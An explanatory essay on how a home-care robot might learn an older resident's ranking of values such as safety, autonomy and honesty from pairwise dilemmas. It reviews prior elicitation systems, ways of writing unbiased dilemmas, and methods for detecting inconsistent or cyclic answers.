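# How a robot can find out a person's ranking of moral values by asking about dilemmas, and how to detect inconsistent answers

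## What a ranking of values is and why a robot would ask for one

Value elicitation means finding out which moral values a person holds, and how they rank them, by asking questions or observing their choices. It is useful in robotics because a robot that helps someone at home repeatedly faces situations in which it cannot respect everything that person cares about. For example, following an unsteady woman down the corridor makes a fall less likely but overrides her wish to walk alone. To act on her behalf, the robot needs to know whether she would put safety or independence first. One way to find out is to describe such situations to her in advance, ask which action she would choose, and use her answers to rank her values.

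A *value* is something a person holds to be morally important and wants actions to respect, such as honesty or safety. Values are more general than preferences. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of software that operates web pages for a user, treats a preference as a constraint on one task (pick the vegan option) and a value as a goal that still needs interpreting in each setting. A *dilemma* is a described situation in which each available action serves one value and sets back another. For example:

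> You have felt dizzy twice this week. Tonight you want to walk to the kitchen by yourself, and you have told the robot to stay where it is. The robot can walk beside you anyway, ready to steady you, or stay where it is.

The first action serves safety. The second serves autonomy, which *RobotValues* (2026), a set of test cases for household robots, defines as the user's freedom to think and decide without outside imposition or covert influence. A *pairwise comparison* asks the person to choose between two options, here two actions that stand for two values. Enough of these comparisons can yield a *value ranking*, an order of one person's values from most to least important. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls this a value system. Others call it a "value hierarchy", but *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) uses that phrase for a design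 document that derives norms from values and technical requirements from norms.

### Whose ranking

People differ in which values they put first, and this affects what a machine should do. In Dignum's example of a self-driving car, putting pleasure first favours protecting the passenger, while putting benevolence first favours protecting pedestrians. In home care, carers and relatives are the people most likely to answer for an older person, and there is some evidence that their answers would differ from the older person's own.

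Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, designed a teddy-bear-shaped robot, Dori, after interviewing 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff. They assumed that older people would have the same goals as their families, and interviewed no older people. In one of their dilemmas, Mr A lets the robot watch him in the bathroom because he has nearly fallen twice, but does not want it to watch him undress. Asked whether the robot should stop filming at once when the older person orders it to, the medical staff leaned towards yes, with an average score of 5.28, and the care workers towards no, with 3.82. The designers then took Dori's ethical settings from the care workers, so older people had no say in how much their own instructions should count.

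Older people do seem to weigh such matters differently from caregivers. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older participants rated having control over the robot and being able to switch it off for privacy higher than caregivers did. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, only children who looked after their parents from afar treated the parents' health and safety as the central concern and weighed everything else against it. Neither study measured anyone's full ranking, but they are reason enough not to use a daughter's ranking in place of her mother's.

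Asking the person also has a moral justification. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* discusses lifting a frail person out of bed, which one older person may regard as a mechanical task and another as a moment of human contact. When both views are legitimate, the disagreement may be impossible to resolve, and the paper proposes leaving the decision to the person being lifted. Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, goes further, arguing that home robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically.

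Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, limit the use of a personal ranking to what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls soft ethics, the choices that remain open after the law and other binding rules have been applied. They expect a care robot to guarantee every patient's safety, but also not to force a pill on a patient when doing so would injure the patient's dignity. So when safety is ranked against other values, it has to mean protection from the risks that a competent adult is free to take.

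### Why a population average does not supply it

The largest collection of moral choices about machines comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The study aimed to measure what societies expect, as a step towards a universal ethics for machines, and its main result is a set of nine averages. For age, the average probability of sparing younger characters exceeds that of sparing older ones by 0.49. If each such scenario set younger characters against older ones, the two probabilities are about 0.75 and 0.25, so the older group was spared in roughly a quarter of the choices, but the average does not identify who made those choices.

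An average preference may not match a given person's, even when it holds across demographic groups. Among the 492,921 respondents who filled in a survey about themselves, Awad and colleagues found that splitting people by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion never reversed the direction of an average preference. Many individual men and women could still lean the other way. The nine factors also concern who survives a crash, so they leave out values such as honesty and privacy that a home-care robot would need to consider.

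It is unclear whether the same data could yield a separate ranking for each respondent. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports low accuracy for models fitted to one person's answers to the 13 scenarios in a session. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), however, claims to infer individual principles quickly from few observations. It uses the norms of a person's group as a first guess about that person, then corrects the guess with the person's own answers. This seems the right use of population data, because it can shorten the questioning, provided that the answers can overturn the guess.

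Averaging the individual models does not help the person whose priorities are unusual. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) studies averaging in a model population divided into a majority and a minority, and counts how often each group gets its way when they disagree. Even without a minority, the average can misrepresent people. If one resident weights safety and autonomy 80 to 20 and her neighbour weights them 20 to 80, the average is 50 to 50, which describes neither of them. Liscio and colleagues also warn that a single consensus may represent no individual.

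### Order, weights and strict priority

Suppose a resident has ranked safety above autonomy. At lunch she refuses a pill because it makes her drowsy and a friend is about to visit (a variation on another dilemma that Kim and colleagues used). Missing this one dose carries a slight risk. The robot can keep prompting her throughout the visit or stop. Her "hierarchy" could mean any of three things, and they do not all lead to the same action.

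The ranking may give only the order of her values. The robot then knows that safety comes before autonomy, but not by how much. That is enough when about as much is at stake on each side. Here a small gain in safety has to be weighed against a large loss of autonomy, so the robot has to ask her or use a default that someone else chose.

It may instead consist of *weights*, numbers for how much each value counts. Suppose safety has weight 3 and autonomy weight 2, and that on a common scale from 0 to 10 prompting would gain 1 in safety and lose 4 in autonomy. The weighted gain is 3 × 1 = 3 and the weighted loss is 2 × 4 = 8, so the robot stops prompting. If skipping the pill is dangerous and prompting would gain 6 in safety, the comparison becomes 18 against 8 and the robot keeps prompting. The weights depend on the scale. If we double every autonomy score and halve the autonomy weight, no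 decision changes. A safety weight of 3 therefore has no meaning until someone defines one unit of safety.

Under *strict priority*, which philosophers call lexical priority, no gain in a lower value can outweigh any loss in a higher one, so the robot prompts her all afternoon. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted such a rule in 2017. Awad and colleagues report that in a dilemma, it gives protecting human life top priority over protecting other animals. The rule is plausible there because few people would trade a human life for any number of pets. In a home, nearly everything a robot does slightly changes the risk of an accident, so if safety had strict priority, the other values would almost never affect the robot's choices. Someone might still want strict priority for honesty, and hold that no convenience excuses a lie.

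If a resident picks the safe action in the kitchen dilemma, that answer fits all three. To tell them apart, the robot has to vary how much is at stake.

### Choices instead of ratings

A dilemma makes the resident choose between values, because she can have more safety only by giving up some autonomy. Asking her to rate the importance of each value from 1 to 5 would be simpler, but she could sincerely answer 5 every time, and the robot would learn nothing about what to do when two values conflict.

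The wording of a questionnaire also causes problems. Donati and colleagues object to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used surveys because terms such as "benevolence" already imply approval, so people tend to assume benevolence is good whatever is at stake. Liscio and colleagues add that direct questions about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match behaviour. This objection also applies to dilemmas, which are more concrete but still hypothetical. Liscio and colleagues propose looking at what people do and the reasons they give for it.

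The method of paired choices is about a century old. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone paired each of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, for a total of 171 pairs (19 × 18 / 2). He had 266 students at the University of Chicago underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if the two seemed equal. He wanted to measure how far apart the offences were in seriousness, as well as their order. If 90 per cent of judges call A worse than B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B must be further apart than B and C. He assumed that the perceived seriousness of an offence varies around an average along a bell curve, converted each percentage into a distance on that curve, and combined the distances into one scale. His derivation begins with one person answering the same list several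 hundred times, but he used answers from 266 people who each completed it once, which he called a weak point in the argument. The resulting scale describes the group rather than any particular student. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later judged paired comparisons far more sensitive than scales built from statements, though harder to apply to social issues in general.

### What the answers measure

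On one view, the robot is uncovering values that the person already has. Donati and colleagues compare moral values to the fragility of a glass, a disposition that exists before anyone drops the glass. Similarly, a helpful person is one who would help if someone needed it. In their model, a disposition links a setting and a set of available actions to the action that the person would choose. The designer scores each action from 1 to 5 on four scales: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, fit with social norms and fit with personal experience. The respondent reads a scenario, chooses an action and scores her reasons on the same scales. The system records a disposition only if her scores are similar enough to the designer's. To measure similarity, it compares the two sets of scores scale by scale, then divides the sum of the smaller numbers by the sum of the larger ones. One scenario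 describes a private park with ripe fruit, an open gate and nobody about. If the designer scores taking the fruit as (1, 4, 1, 3) and the respondent justifies taking it with (1, 5, 1, 5), the similarity is 9/12 = 0.75, which passes a threshold of 0.7.

This is a formal proposal that its designers did not test in an experiment. They assume that people act consistently in similar settings and attribute exceptions to interference, so a kind person who snaps at a colleague on a dreadful day is still kind. Their model is also less restrictive than a ranking, because it allows someone to choose X over Y in one setting and Y over X in a slightly different one, or to switch to Y when a third option appears. Someone who ranks safety above autonomy is asserting that the order holds across a range of situations.

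On the other view, the person forms the priority, at least in part, while answering. Liscio and colleagues come close to this when they write that people can often express their values only in concrete situations and that values can be "emergent". They also call value preferences implicit, so they do not deny that something was there beforehand, but they want the machine to help the person reflect. The difference between the views matters when a robot asks the same question twice. If the priority already existed, the second answer measures it again, and a conflict means that something disturbed one of the answers or that the situations differed in a way that matters to the person. If the person is still working out the priority, the first question may have changed the second answer, and the conflict may be a step in their thinking. Neither paper tests its view against the other view, so a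 designer has little reason to treat the first answer as the true one.

### A resident and her ten answers

Take a home-care robot that works in a small shared house for older people, and one resident whose priorities it has to learn. It asks her about five values:

- safety (S): protection from physical harm;
- autonomy (A): her freedom to decide for herself;
- honesty (H): that the robot does not deceive her or anyone else;
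- privacy (P): limits on who can observe her or learn about her;
- fairness between residents (F): that the robot divides its time and help among the people in the house according to their needs.

Five values make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and the robot asks her about one dilemma for each pair. In the kitchen dilemma, she wants the robot to walk beside her, so she ranks safety above autonomy. All ten answers are below, and the first three form a cycle.

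| Comparison | Value she put first |
|---|---|
| S against A | S |
| A against H | A |
| H against S | H |
| S against P | S |
| S against F | S |
| A against P | A |
| A against F | A |
| H against P | H |
| H against F | H |
| P against F | P |

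## Systems that have questioned people about their values

The robot in the shared house asks one resident about dilemmas and ranks her values from her answers. Researchers have built several systems that do part of this. Some question ethicists and others question ordinary users. The systems' outputs range from a rule for choosing actions to the name of a moral theory.

Judging by its title, the closest precedent is *Human-Robot Dialogue that Elicits The Alignment of Moral Principles For Driverless Vehicles* (Angelopoulos and Estivill-Castro, 2024), a five-page paper from that year's ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction. It combines a robot, a dialogue and moral principles, but it is about driving rather than care.

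### A rule learned from ethicists' verdicts

A longer line of work starts from the judgments of experts. In 2006 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, with a colleague, presented MedEthEx, a prototype adviser on medical ethics. It handled dilemmas involving the duties to do good, avoid harm and respect the patient's autonomy. It learned a principle for balancing these duties from cases on which ethicists agreed, and the Andersons later used that principle to guide a robot. MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale for each, but its successor, GenEth, builds both from scratch by questioning an ethicist.

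Anderson and Anderson work through one such dialogue in *GENETH*. A machine reminds a patient to take a drug, the patient refuses, and the machine can notify an overseer or not. In the first case, the patient will be harmed without the drug, and the ethicist judges that the machine should notify the overseer. GenEth prompts the ethicist for the feature that makes notifying better. The ethicist answers that not notifying involves harm, so GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm and scores notifying +1 and not notifying −1 on that duty.

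In the second case, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the machine should not notify. The only feature entered, benefit to the patient, favours notifying. GenEth requires the preferred action to do better on at least one duty, so it prompts the ethicist for a missing feature. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy, then scores the first case for it too.

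The third case, in which the drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, produces a contradiction. The ethicist wants the machine to notify, but the case has the same scores as the second case, which received the opposite verdict. GenEth prompts the ethicist either to change one of the verdicts or to find a difference between the cases. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit to run from −2 to +2 and gives the third case the extreme scores. Later, a case in which the patient does not respond at all produces another contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by adding a new feature, interaction with the patient.

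To rank two actions, GenEth subtracts one action's score from the other's for each duty. For the first three cases, the differences (notify minus not notify) are as follows.

| Case | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without the drug | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Slightly more comfort | 0 | +2 | −2 | Do not notify |
| Severe symptoms vanish | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

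The program has to find a rule that accepts the better action in each case and rejects the same comparison with the actions swapped. It begins with a rule that accepts everything, which amounts to treating all actions as equally good. Then it raises the minimum difference that the rule demands on each duty. With the first case alone, a minimum of −2 on harm accepts both the case (+2) and its reversal (−2), whereas a minimum of −1 accepts only the case. If raising the minimums also shuts out a verdict that the ethicist gave, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it. After three cases, the rule accepts notifying if any one of these clauses holds:

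- the difference on avoiding harm is at least 1;
- the difference on benefit is at least 3;
- the difference is at least −1 on avoiding harm, at least −3 on benefit and at least −1 on autonomy.

In the second case, notifying fails all three clauses because it gains nothing on harm, gains only 2 on benefit and loses 2 on autonomy. Swapping the actions changes the differences to 0, −2 and +2, which satisfy the third clause, so the machine does not notify.

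Anderson and Anderson (2014) justify using clauses instead of weights in *GenEth* by citing their earlier proof that weights cannot capture how duties interact. Weights are enough for these three cases, however. If avoiding harm has weight 4, autonomy 3 and benefit 2, the weighted totals for notifying are 8 − 6 = 2, 4 − 6 = −2 and 8 − 6 = 2, which reproduce all three verdicts. Clauses have the separate advantage of being easy to explain. Each one can be traced to the cases behind it, so a robot can justify what it did by citing a case that an ethicist has judged.

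Anderson and Anderson describe the resulting preference as transitive, meaning that if one action is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third. A robot could then sort any list of actions. The learning procedure does not guarantee this, as the resident's first three answers show. She put safety above autonomy, autonomy above honesty, and honesty above safety. GenEth checks for cases with the same scores and opposite verdicts. Her three answers concern different pairs of values, so this check would find nothing wrong. If we score each value +1 where an action serves it and −1 where the action sets it back, and 0 where it is not involved, a rule with three clauses fits all her answers:

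- accept a gain of at least 1 in safety if honesty loses no more than 1;
- accept a gain of at least 1 in autonomy if safety loses no more than 1;
- accept a gain of at least 1 in honesty if autonomy loses no more than 1.

Suppose the robot has three possible actions, each of which serves one of these values and sets back the other two. The rule ranks the safe action above the one that respects her autonomy, the autonomy-respecting action above the honest one, and the honest action above the safe one. This reproduces the cycle in her preferences, so the robot can't use the rule to choose among the three. A home-care robot that learned this way would need a separate check for cycles.

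To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88 per cent. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles. On those questions, the test measures whether other ethicists share the original verdicts, not whether the principles extend to new dilemmas.

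The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not decide questions on which ethicists disagree. But this dilemma closely resembles the conflict between safety and autonomy that a home-care robot faces every day, and the robot has to do something. Here too, the robot should ask the person being treated.

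### Classifying a user by moral theory

Another approach is to find out which general theory of ethics a person accepts and let the machine apply it. Rautenbach and Keet designed a model called Genet (unrelated to GenEth) in which the user chooses the machine's moral theory. Most users do not know the names of the theories, so Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, built three programs to work it out for them. Each assigns a user to one of four theories:

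- utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good they do overall;
- deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good;
- divine command theory, which holds that right actions are those God commands;
- egoism, which tells each person to pursue their own interest.

Users of the first program rate how much they agree with 34 statements from existing psychological questionnaires. The program averages the ratings for each questionnaire, converts each average into a percentage of the maximum and compares it with a cut-off. A score above 50 per cent counts towards divine command theory, for example, while egoism needs only 25 per cent. Seakgwa chose the lower figure because people in an earlier study had scored low on the egoism questionnaire. The result therefore depends on the cut-offs as well as on the user's answers.

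The second program comes closer to asking about values. It presents 31 short scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, and users rate each scenario from 1 to 5. To separate utilitarians from deontologists, it predicts how a person would respond to dilemmas about sacrificing someone for a greater good:

D = 3.25 − 0.21 × care − 0.09 × fairness + 0.04 × loyalty − 0.04 × authority − 0.16 × sanctity

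Seakgwa first set the cut-off at 2.70, the average response in an earlier study, but this classified implausibly few people as utilitarians. Seakgwa then lowered it by one standard deviation, to 1.58. The formula itself may be wrong. Given the average value scores from the same study (3.46 for care, 3.33 for fairness, 2.42 for loyalty, 2.74 for authority and 2.40 for sanctity), it should return the average response of 2.70, but it returns 1.83. With those averages, the constant should be about 4.12, not 3.25, so lowering the cut-off probably compensated for an error in the formula.

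The third program presents thought experiments (the thesis gives their number as both six and eight) and asks which of four principles the user would apply to each. The principle the user picks most often determines the theory. If two or three theories tie, the program shows the user situations where they applied the competing principles and asks which one presents the most important moral decision. The theory linked to the chosen situation gains a point. If the tie remains, the program tells the user it could not identify a theory. The tie-break is questionable, because someone can find a situation important without being more committed to the principle they applied there.

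This program began as a pairwise method. Verheyen and Peterson had asked people how morally similar two cases were, for all 45 pairs of ten cases, and had used the answers to map which principles covered which cases. Seakgwa dropped the comparisons because a map of similar cases does not show which theory a person prefers. The questions also differ from the resident's because judging that two situations are alike does not require anyone to give up one value for another.

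Seakgwa evaluated the three programs online with 20 people. All were acceptably easy to use, but they were equally inaccurate at classifying people when compared with other measures of their moral views. Seakgwa concludes that even established questionnaires cannot predict at least some people's moral judgements.

The sample is too small to show much about which program is better, or even whether either works modestly well. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The utilitarianism questionnaire's correlations with other measures were no higher than 0.40 when its developers tested it on 960 people. A study of 20 people would usually miss a relationship of that size.

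Those developers also suggested an explanation that would still apply with a larger sample. They thought that ordinary people have broad moral tendencies rather than explicit theories, and that their judgements are unlikely to be fully consistent across contexts. If they are right, most users have no single theory for a program designed to identify one to find. A value ranking is less demanding because the resident can put honesty above privacy without accepting a theory that explains why, but the ranking must still hold across situations.

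### Conversations about context and meaning

Some systems ask more open-ended questions, which makes it easier to find out in which situations a person's priority holds and what they mean by a value.

In *Contextualised Value Model*, Saveur (2024) programmed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to discuss everyday situations with people and remember which values mattered to them in each context. The work was part of a project on robots that support the health and well-being of Dutch primary school children. Using techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, the robot invites people to consider someone else's perspective and asks open questions to clarify what they think or challenge their assumptions.

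The memory has to record context because the same person can rank values differently in different situations. In one of Saveur's examples, someone puts honesty first when giving feedback at work but kindness first when supporting a friend. A robot that stored only "honesty above kindness" would apply the wrong ranking when the person is supporting a friend, and might treat the two answers as a contradiction. The resident could likewise sincerely put safety above privacy in the kitchen and the reverse in the bathroom.

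Saveur tested the robot with 54 people in two groups. The robot used a memory built up from the conversation with one group, and a memory with random contents with the other. This is a good comparison because only the memory differed. Saveur reports that the working memory made the conversation personal and relevant, but made no significant difference to how likeable or intelligent people found the robot, or to their awareness of their own and other people's values.

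Such conversations may still be useful despite the last result, because both groups had been thinking about their values and may have learned something, regardless of what the robot remembered. Saveur also argues that the effects need to be observed over a longer period. For home care, though, it matters more whether the stored values lead the robot to act as the person would want, and measuring value awareness does not show this.

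People who agree on a ranking can also disagree about what the words in it mean. Two residents might both put autonomy first, one because she wants the robot to leave her alone and the other because she wants it to ask before helping. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) addresses this with Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that uses dialogue to learn how an individual defines a value. The aim is to build a reward model, a program that scores an agent's behaviour by what the person wants.

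In the first of two studies, the system learned what participants meant by "respectful" behaviour, using a simple simulated world in which several agents farm apples. In the second, it used Moral Machine scenarios to learn how each participant decides moral dilemmas. Both studies compared the system with another language-based method and with supervised learning, which fits a model to examples labelled by people. The comparison with supervised learning matters because models fitted only to one person's choices in Moral Machine scenarios have had low accuracy, and a dialogue can also collect the person's reasons.

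Reasons are especially useful with these scenarios because the two groups at risk can differ in several ways at once, such as age, number and whether they are crossing legally. If someone spares three children crossing legally rather than one adult crossing illegally, the choice alone does not show which of these differences decided it. The first study is closer to the needs of a care robot, since respect is part of everyday help and such a robot will almost never have to choose whom to run over. Even so, defining respect does not settle whether it should come before safety.

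Moral Graph Elicitation uses more open-ended questioning. A language model interviews people about their values, and 500 Americans took part in a trial. The method combines their answers into a shared graph. It does not produce a pairwise ranking of any one participant's values, so a robot could not use its output to tell whether a particular resident puts privacy before safety.

### How the systems compare

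Of the systems below, only GenEth is known to check whether answers contradict each other, and it was built to find a consensus among ethicists. Its method of handling contradictions would still suit a home-care robot, which could ask the resident what distinguishes two situations before assuming she made a mistake. The open conversations are better for discovering what she means, but they do not by themselves rank her values. A dash marks a feature that is not established.

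| System | Robot or screen | Individual or group | Type of question | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-vehicle dialogue | Robot | — | Dialogue | — |
| MedEthEx | Screen; its principle later guided a robot | Group: ethicists | Verdicts on cases | — |
| GenEth | Screen | Group: ethicists | Pairwise: two actions in a case | Finds cases with the same scores and opposite verdicts |
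| Seakgwa's questionnaires | Screen | Individual | Ratings of statements | Attention checks only |
| Seakgwa's value scenarios | Screen | Individual | Ratings of scenarios | Attention checks only |
| Seakgwa's thought experiments | Screen | Individual | Choice of one principle from four | Attention checks and a tie-break |
| Saveur's Nao | Robot | Individual | Open conversation about scenarios | — |
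| Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment | Screen | Individual | Dialogue | — |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Screen | Group, through individual interviews | Open interview | — |

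## Writing the dilemmas and putting them without steering the answer

If one of the ten dilemmas is about honesty and safety but also puts the resident's independence at stake, or if it describes one action more favorably than the other, the robot may record a priority that she does not hold. The robot's remarks while asking can have the same effect.

### Repairing a faulty dilemma

In the comparison between honesty and safety, she put honesty first. Suppose a designer's first draft of that dilemma read:

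> A woman down the road slipped on icy steps last week and broke her hip. Your own front steps are icy this morning, and you want to go to the hairdresser. Should the robot keep you safe with a harmless fib that the hairdresser has cancelled, or let you go out and risk a fall?

The designer should start by listing what each action does for all five values, including the three that the dilemma is not about.

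| Value | Robot tells the fib | Robot tells no fib |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | She stays off the ice | She may fall |
| Honesty | The robot deceives her | The robot does not deceive her |
| Autonomy | She misses an outing she had chosen | She goes out as she chose |
| Privacy | No difference | No difference |
| Fairness | No difference | No difference |

The problem is in the autonomy row, because she could reject the fib either because she hates being lied to or because she wants her hair done, and the robot would record "honesty above safety" in both cases. To keep autonomy equal between the two options, she has to be able to go out whichever action the robot takes. The robot could instead lie to the caretaker, who will grit the steps at once if he hears that someone has slipped. But a false alarm might call him away from another resident, which would introduce fairness, so the dilemma also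 has to specify that he is free.

Unequal stakes can also hide a person's ranking. Someone who generally puts honesty first might still choose a fib over a broken hip, because the injury is so much worse. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, faced a simpler version of this problem when they wrote nine dilemmas about whom a robot should help first. They used the dilemmas to test language models rather than people. In one, the robot can first rebook either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller, and whoever has to wait risks a 24-hour delay. The stakes match because either person could suffer the same loss. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge, though, that some of their dilemmas about age involve unequal physical risks for the two sides.

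Honesty and safety have no common unit, so the designer can only roughly match losses in one with losses in the other, by comparing how likely each loss is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can put it right. A small chance of a bruise is a reasonable match for a small lie. Adjusting the stakes until both losses feel equally bad to the resident would be a mistake, because how bad they feel depends partly on her priorities, which the robot is trying to find out.

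The wording also favours the lie, through "keep you safe", "harmless fib" and "risk a fall", and so does the neighbour's broken hip. Such imbalances can be harder to spot. *When I Choose for You* (Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) gives the example of a terminally ill patient who asks whether they are getting better. The dilemma's text mentions the distress the truth might cause and the comfort a lie might bring, but not what the patient would lose by being deceived, such as the chance to say goodbye. The answer options favour the truth, since "Lie to the patient" sounds worse than "Tell the truth". A designer can avoid both problems by describing each action plainly and giving it one gain and one loss.

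Finally, the draft leaves an easy way out. She might say that the robot should grit the steps itself, which is sensible but reveals nothing about her priorities. The repaired dilemma rules this out:

> There is a little frost on the front steps, and you are about to leave for the hairdresser. The caretaker is free, but he will grit the steps before lunch only if someone has slipped. Nobody has, and the robot cannot grit them itself. If the robot tells him that nobody has slipped, he knows the truth, and you walk down frosty steps with a small chance of a bruise. If it tells him that someone has slipped, you walk down gritted steps, and he believes something false.

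She should still be free to say that she cannot choose. Forcing an answer would hide a tie.

### Which option comes first

Some people tend to pick the first or last option they hear, and the robot cannot tell this habit from a real priority by asking only one question. It can later present a similar dilemma with the options reversed. If both dilemmas set honesty against safety, someone who always picks the first option will choose honesty once and safety once.

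Ng and Kasneci always listed the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status first. To check for bias from this order, they lowered the share of first-option choices by 5 and then 10 percentage points throughout, and found that their comparison of countries hardly changed. But subtracting the same amount from every country's share can hardly change which country comes out higher, so order may still have mattered more in some dilemmas than in others.

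For the resident's ten pairs, the designer can balance the order by listing the options as S–A, A–H, H–P, P–F, F–S, S–H, H–F, F–A, A–P and P–S. Each value then comes first twice and second twice. Order can still affect any one answer, but it won't favour the same value throughout.

The kitchen dilemma needs this treatment too. It opens with her dizziness, lists the safe action first and adds that the robot would be "ready to steady you", but it has no matching phrase about the pleasure of walking alone. She put safety first, and the wording may have influenced her. A fairer version would sometimes begin with her wish to walk by herself and would describe what she gains when the robot stays where it is.

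### Why one dilemma per pair is not enough

Even in a well-written dilemma, the story can affect the answer. Wiedemann and colleagues investigated choices made on another person's behalf. Twenty participants each sat beside a research assistant and read 42 dilemmas, which ChatGPT had written and the researchers had checked in an online survey. After each one, the assistant asked, "What should I do?" The participant chose between a rule-based action and one that aimed at the best outcome, with the two answers switching sides of the screen.

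The dilemmas fell into seven categories, and Wiedemann and colleagues compared six of them with the seventh, truth against compassion. Only dilemmas about personal relationships produced significantly more rule-based choices (p = .037). In their statistical model, a typical participant facing a typical dilemma had about a 53 per cent chance of making the rule-based choice when truth conflicted with compassion, and about 95 per cent when the dilemma concerned a personal relationship. The data are preliminary, and the size of this difference is very uncertain. The result would also fail a standard correction for six comparisons, which would require a p-value below about .008.

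A more useful result for a designer is that the dilemma predicted the answer much better than the person did. In the same model, the variance between dilemmas was 1.943, almost seven times the variance between people (0.285). Inferring a general priority from one story is therefore risky. The participants may still have had stable priorities, because the model measured only their overall leaning towards rules, and two people with the same leaning can rank honesty and privacy differently.

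Language models show a similar sensitivity. In Ng and Kasneci's Chinese-language tests, the models strongly favoured the younger person in 14 of 16 sets of answers to a care dilemma about whether to comfort a child or a grandparent. They leaned towards the older person in 13 of 16 sets for a public services dilemma, about whether to give the last chance of welfare support to a young jobless adult or an older adult with chronic needs. Ng and Kasneci suggest that the difference may reflect legitimate variation between settings. It may also have little to do with age, because only the older applicant had chronic needs.

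One remedy is to keep the conflict and change the setting. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, chose three real requests for advice that set personal interests against obligations to others. One was about a job offer, one about a family quarrel over a career and one about moving out. They rotated the order across 200 people, so that the effect of any one story would tend to average out. A robot questioning one resident can't average across people, so it has to vary the dilemmas within her own set of questions, preferably changing one thing at a time.

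The frosty-steps dilemma could have these variants:

| What changes | New version | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The lie to the caretaker comes first | She tends to pick the first or the last option |
| Stakes | The ice is thick and she could easily break a hip | She weighs honesty against safety and does not give honesty strict priority |
| Setting | She has to stay calm because of her blood pressure, and asks the robot whether her football team won; it lost | It matters to her who is being deceived, or what about |

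The football version is necessary because honesty, as the robot defines it for her, includes not deceiving her, and the lie to the caretaker tests only whether she minds the robot deceiving someone else. But the new version cannot keep autonomy perfectly balanced. *RobotValues* counts covert influence as a loss of autonomy, and a lie told to her is covert influence even when it leaves her plans unchanged. Some pairs of values overlap too much for any story to separate them completely. A different answer is also only a clue, since people sometimes change their answers without any influence.

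### When ordinary talk changes the answer

A robot can affect moral judgements without trying to persuade anyone. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), studied robots that ask for clarification when a command is ambiguous. Such robots typically ask before checking whether the command is acceptable. If someone tells the robot to punch Sean and it asks which Sean, it seems willing to punch one of them.

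Jackson and Williams showed 58 people online videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. The participants first rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Half then watched a video in which a person asked the robot to inspect "the computer", and the robot asked whether to inspect the left or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "knock over" in place of "inspect". Everyone then repeated the ratings.

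Participants who had seen the "knock over" exchange now considered the act more permissible. Their ratings had risen by about one standard deviation more than the other group's, a large effect. The data were about 310 times more likely if the groups differed than if they did not (a Bayes factor of 309.6). The evidence that these participants also thought the robot considered the act more permissible was about as strong (a Bayes factor of 331.1). *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* reported an earlier experiment with written dialogues, in which the Bayes factor for the weakening of the norm was 1069.

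The robot's question may not have caused the change in ratings, though. Only one group heard a person ask for the damage, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that this request, or thinking about the act again, could have changed the ratings. They also do not know how long the change lasts.

The result still matters here because "Should I do this or that?" is also the natural way to ask about a dilemma. A robot that asks the resident whether it should lie to the caretaker seems willing to lie. This could make lying seem less serious to her while the robot is trying to find out how much honesty matters to her. Introducing the case as imaginary and referring to "the robot" rather than "I" would be safer, although nobody has tested whether this helps. Jackson and Williams suggest answering an immoral command with "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" That may work for a command,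 but in a dilemma, "Do you really want me to lie?" would push the resident towards honesty.

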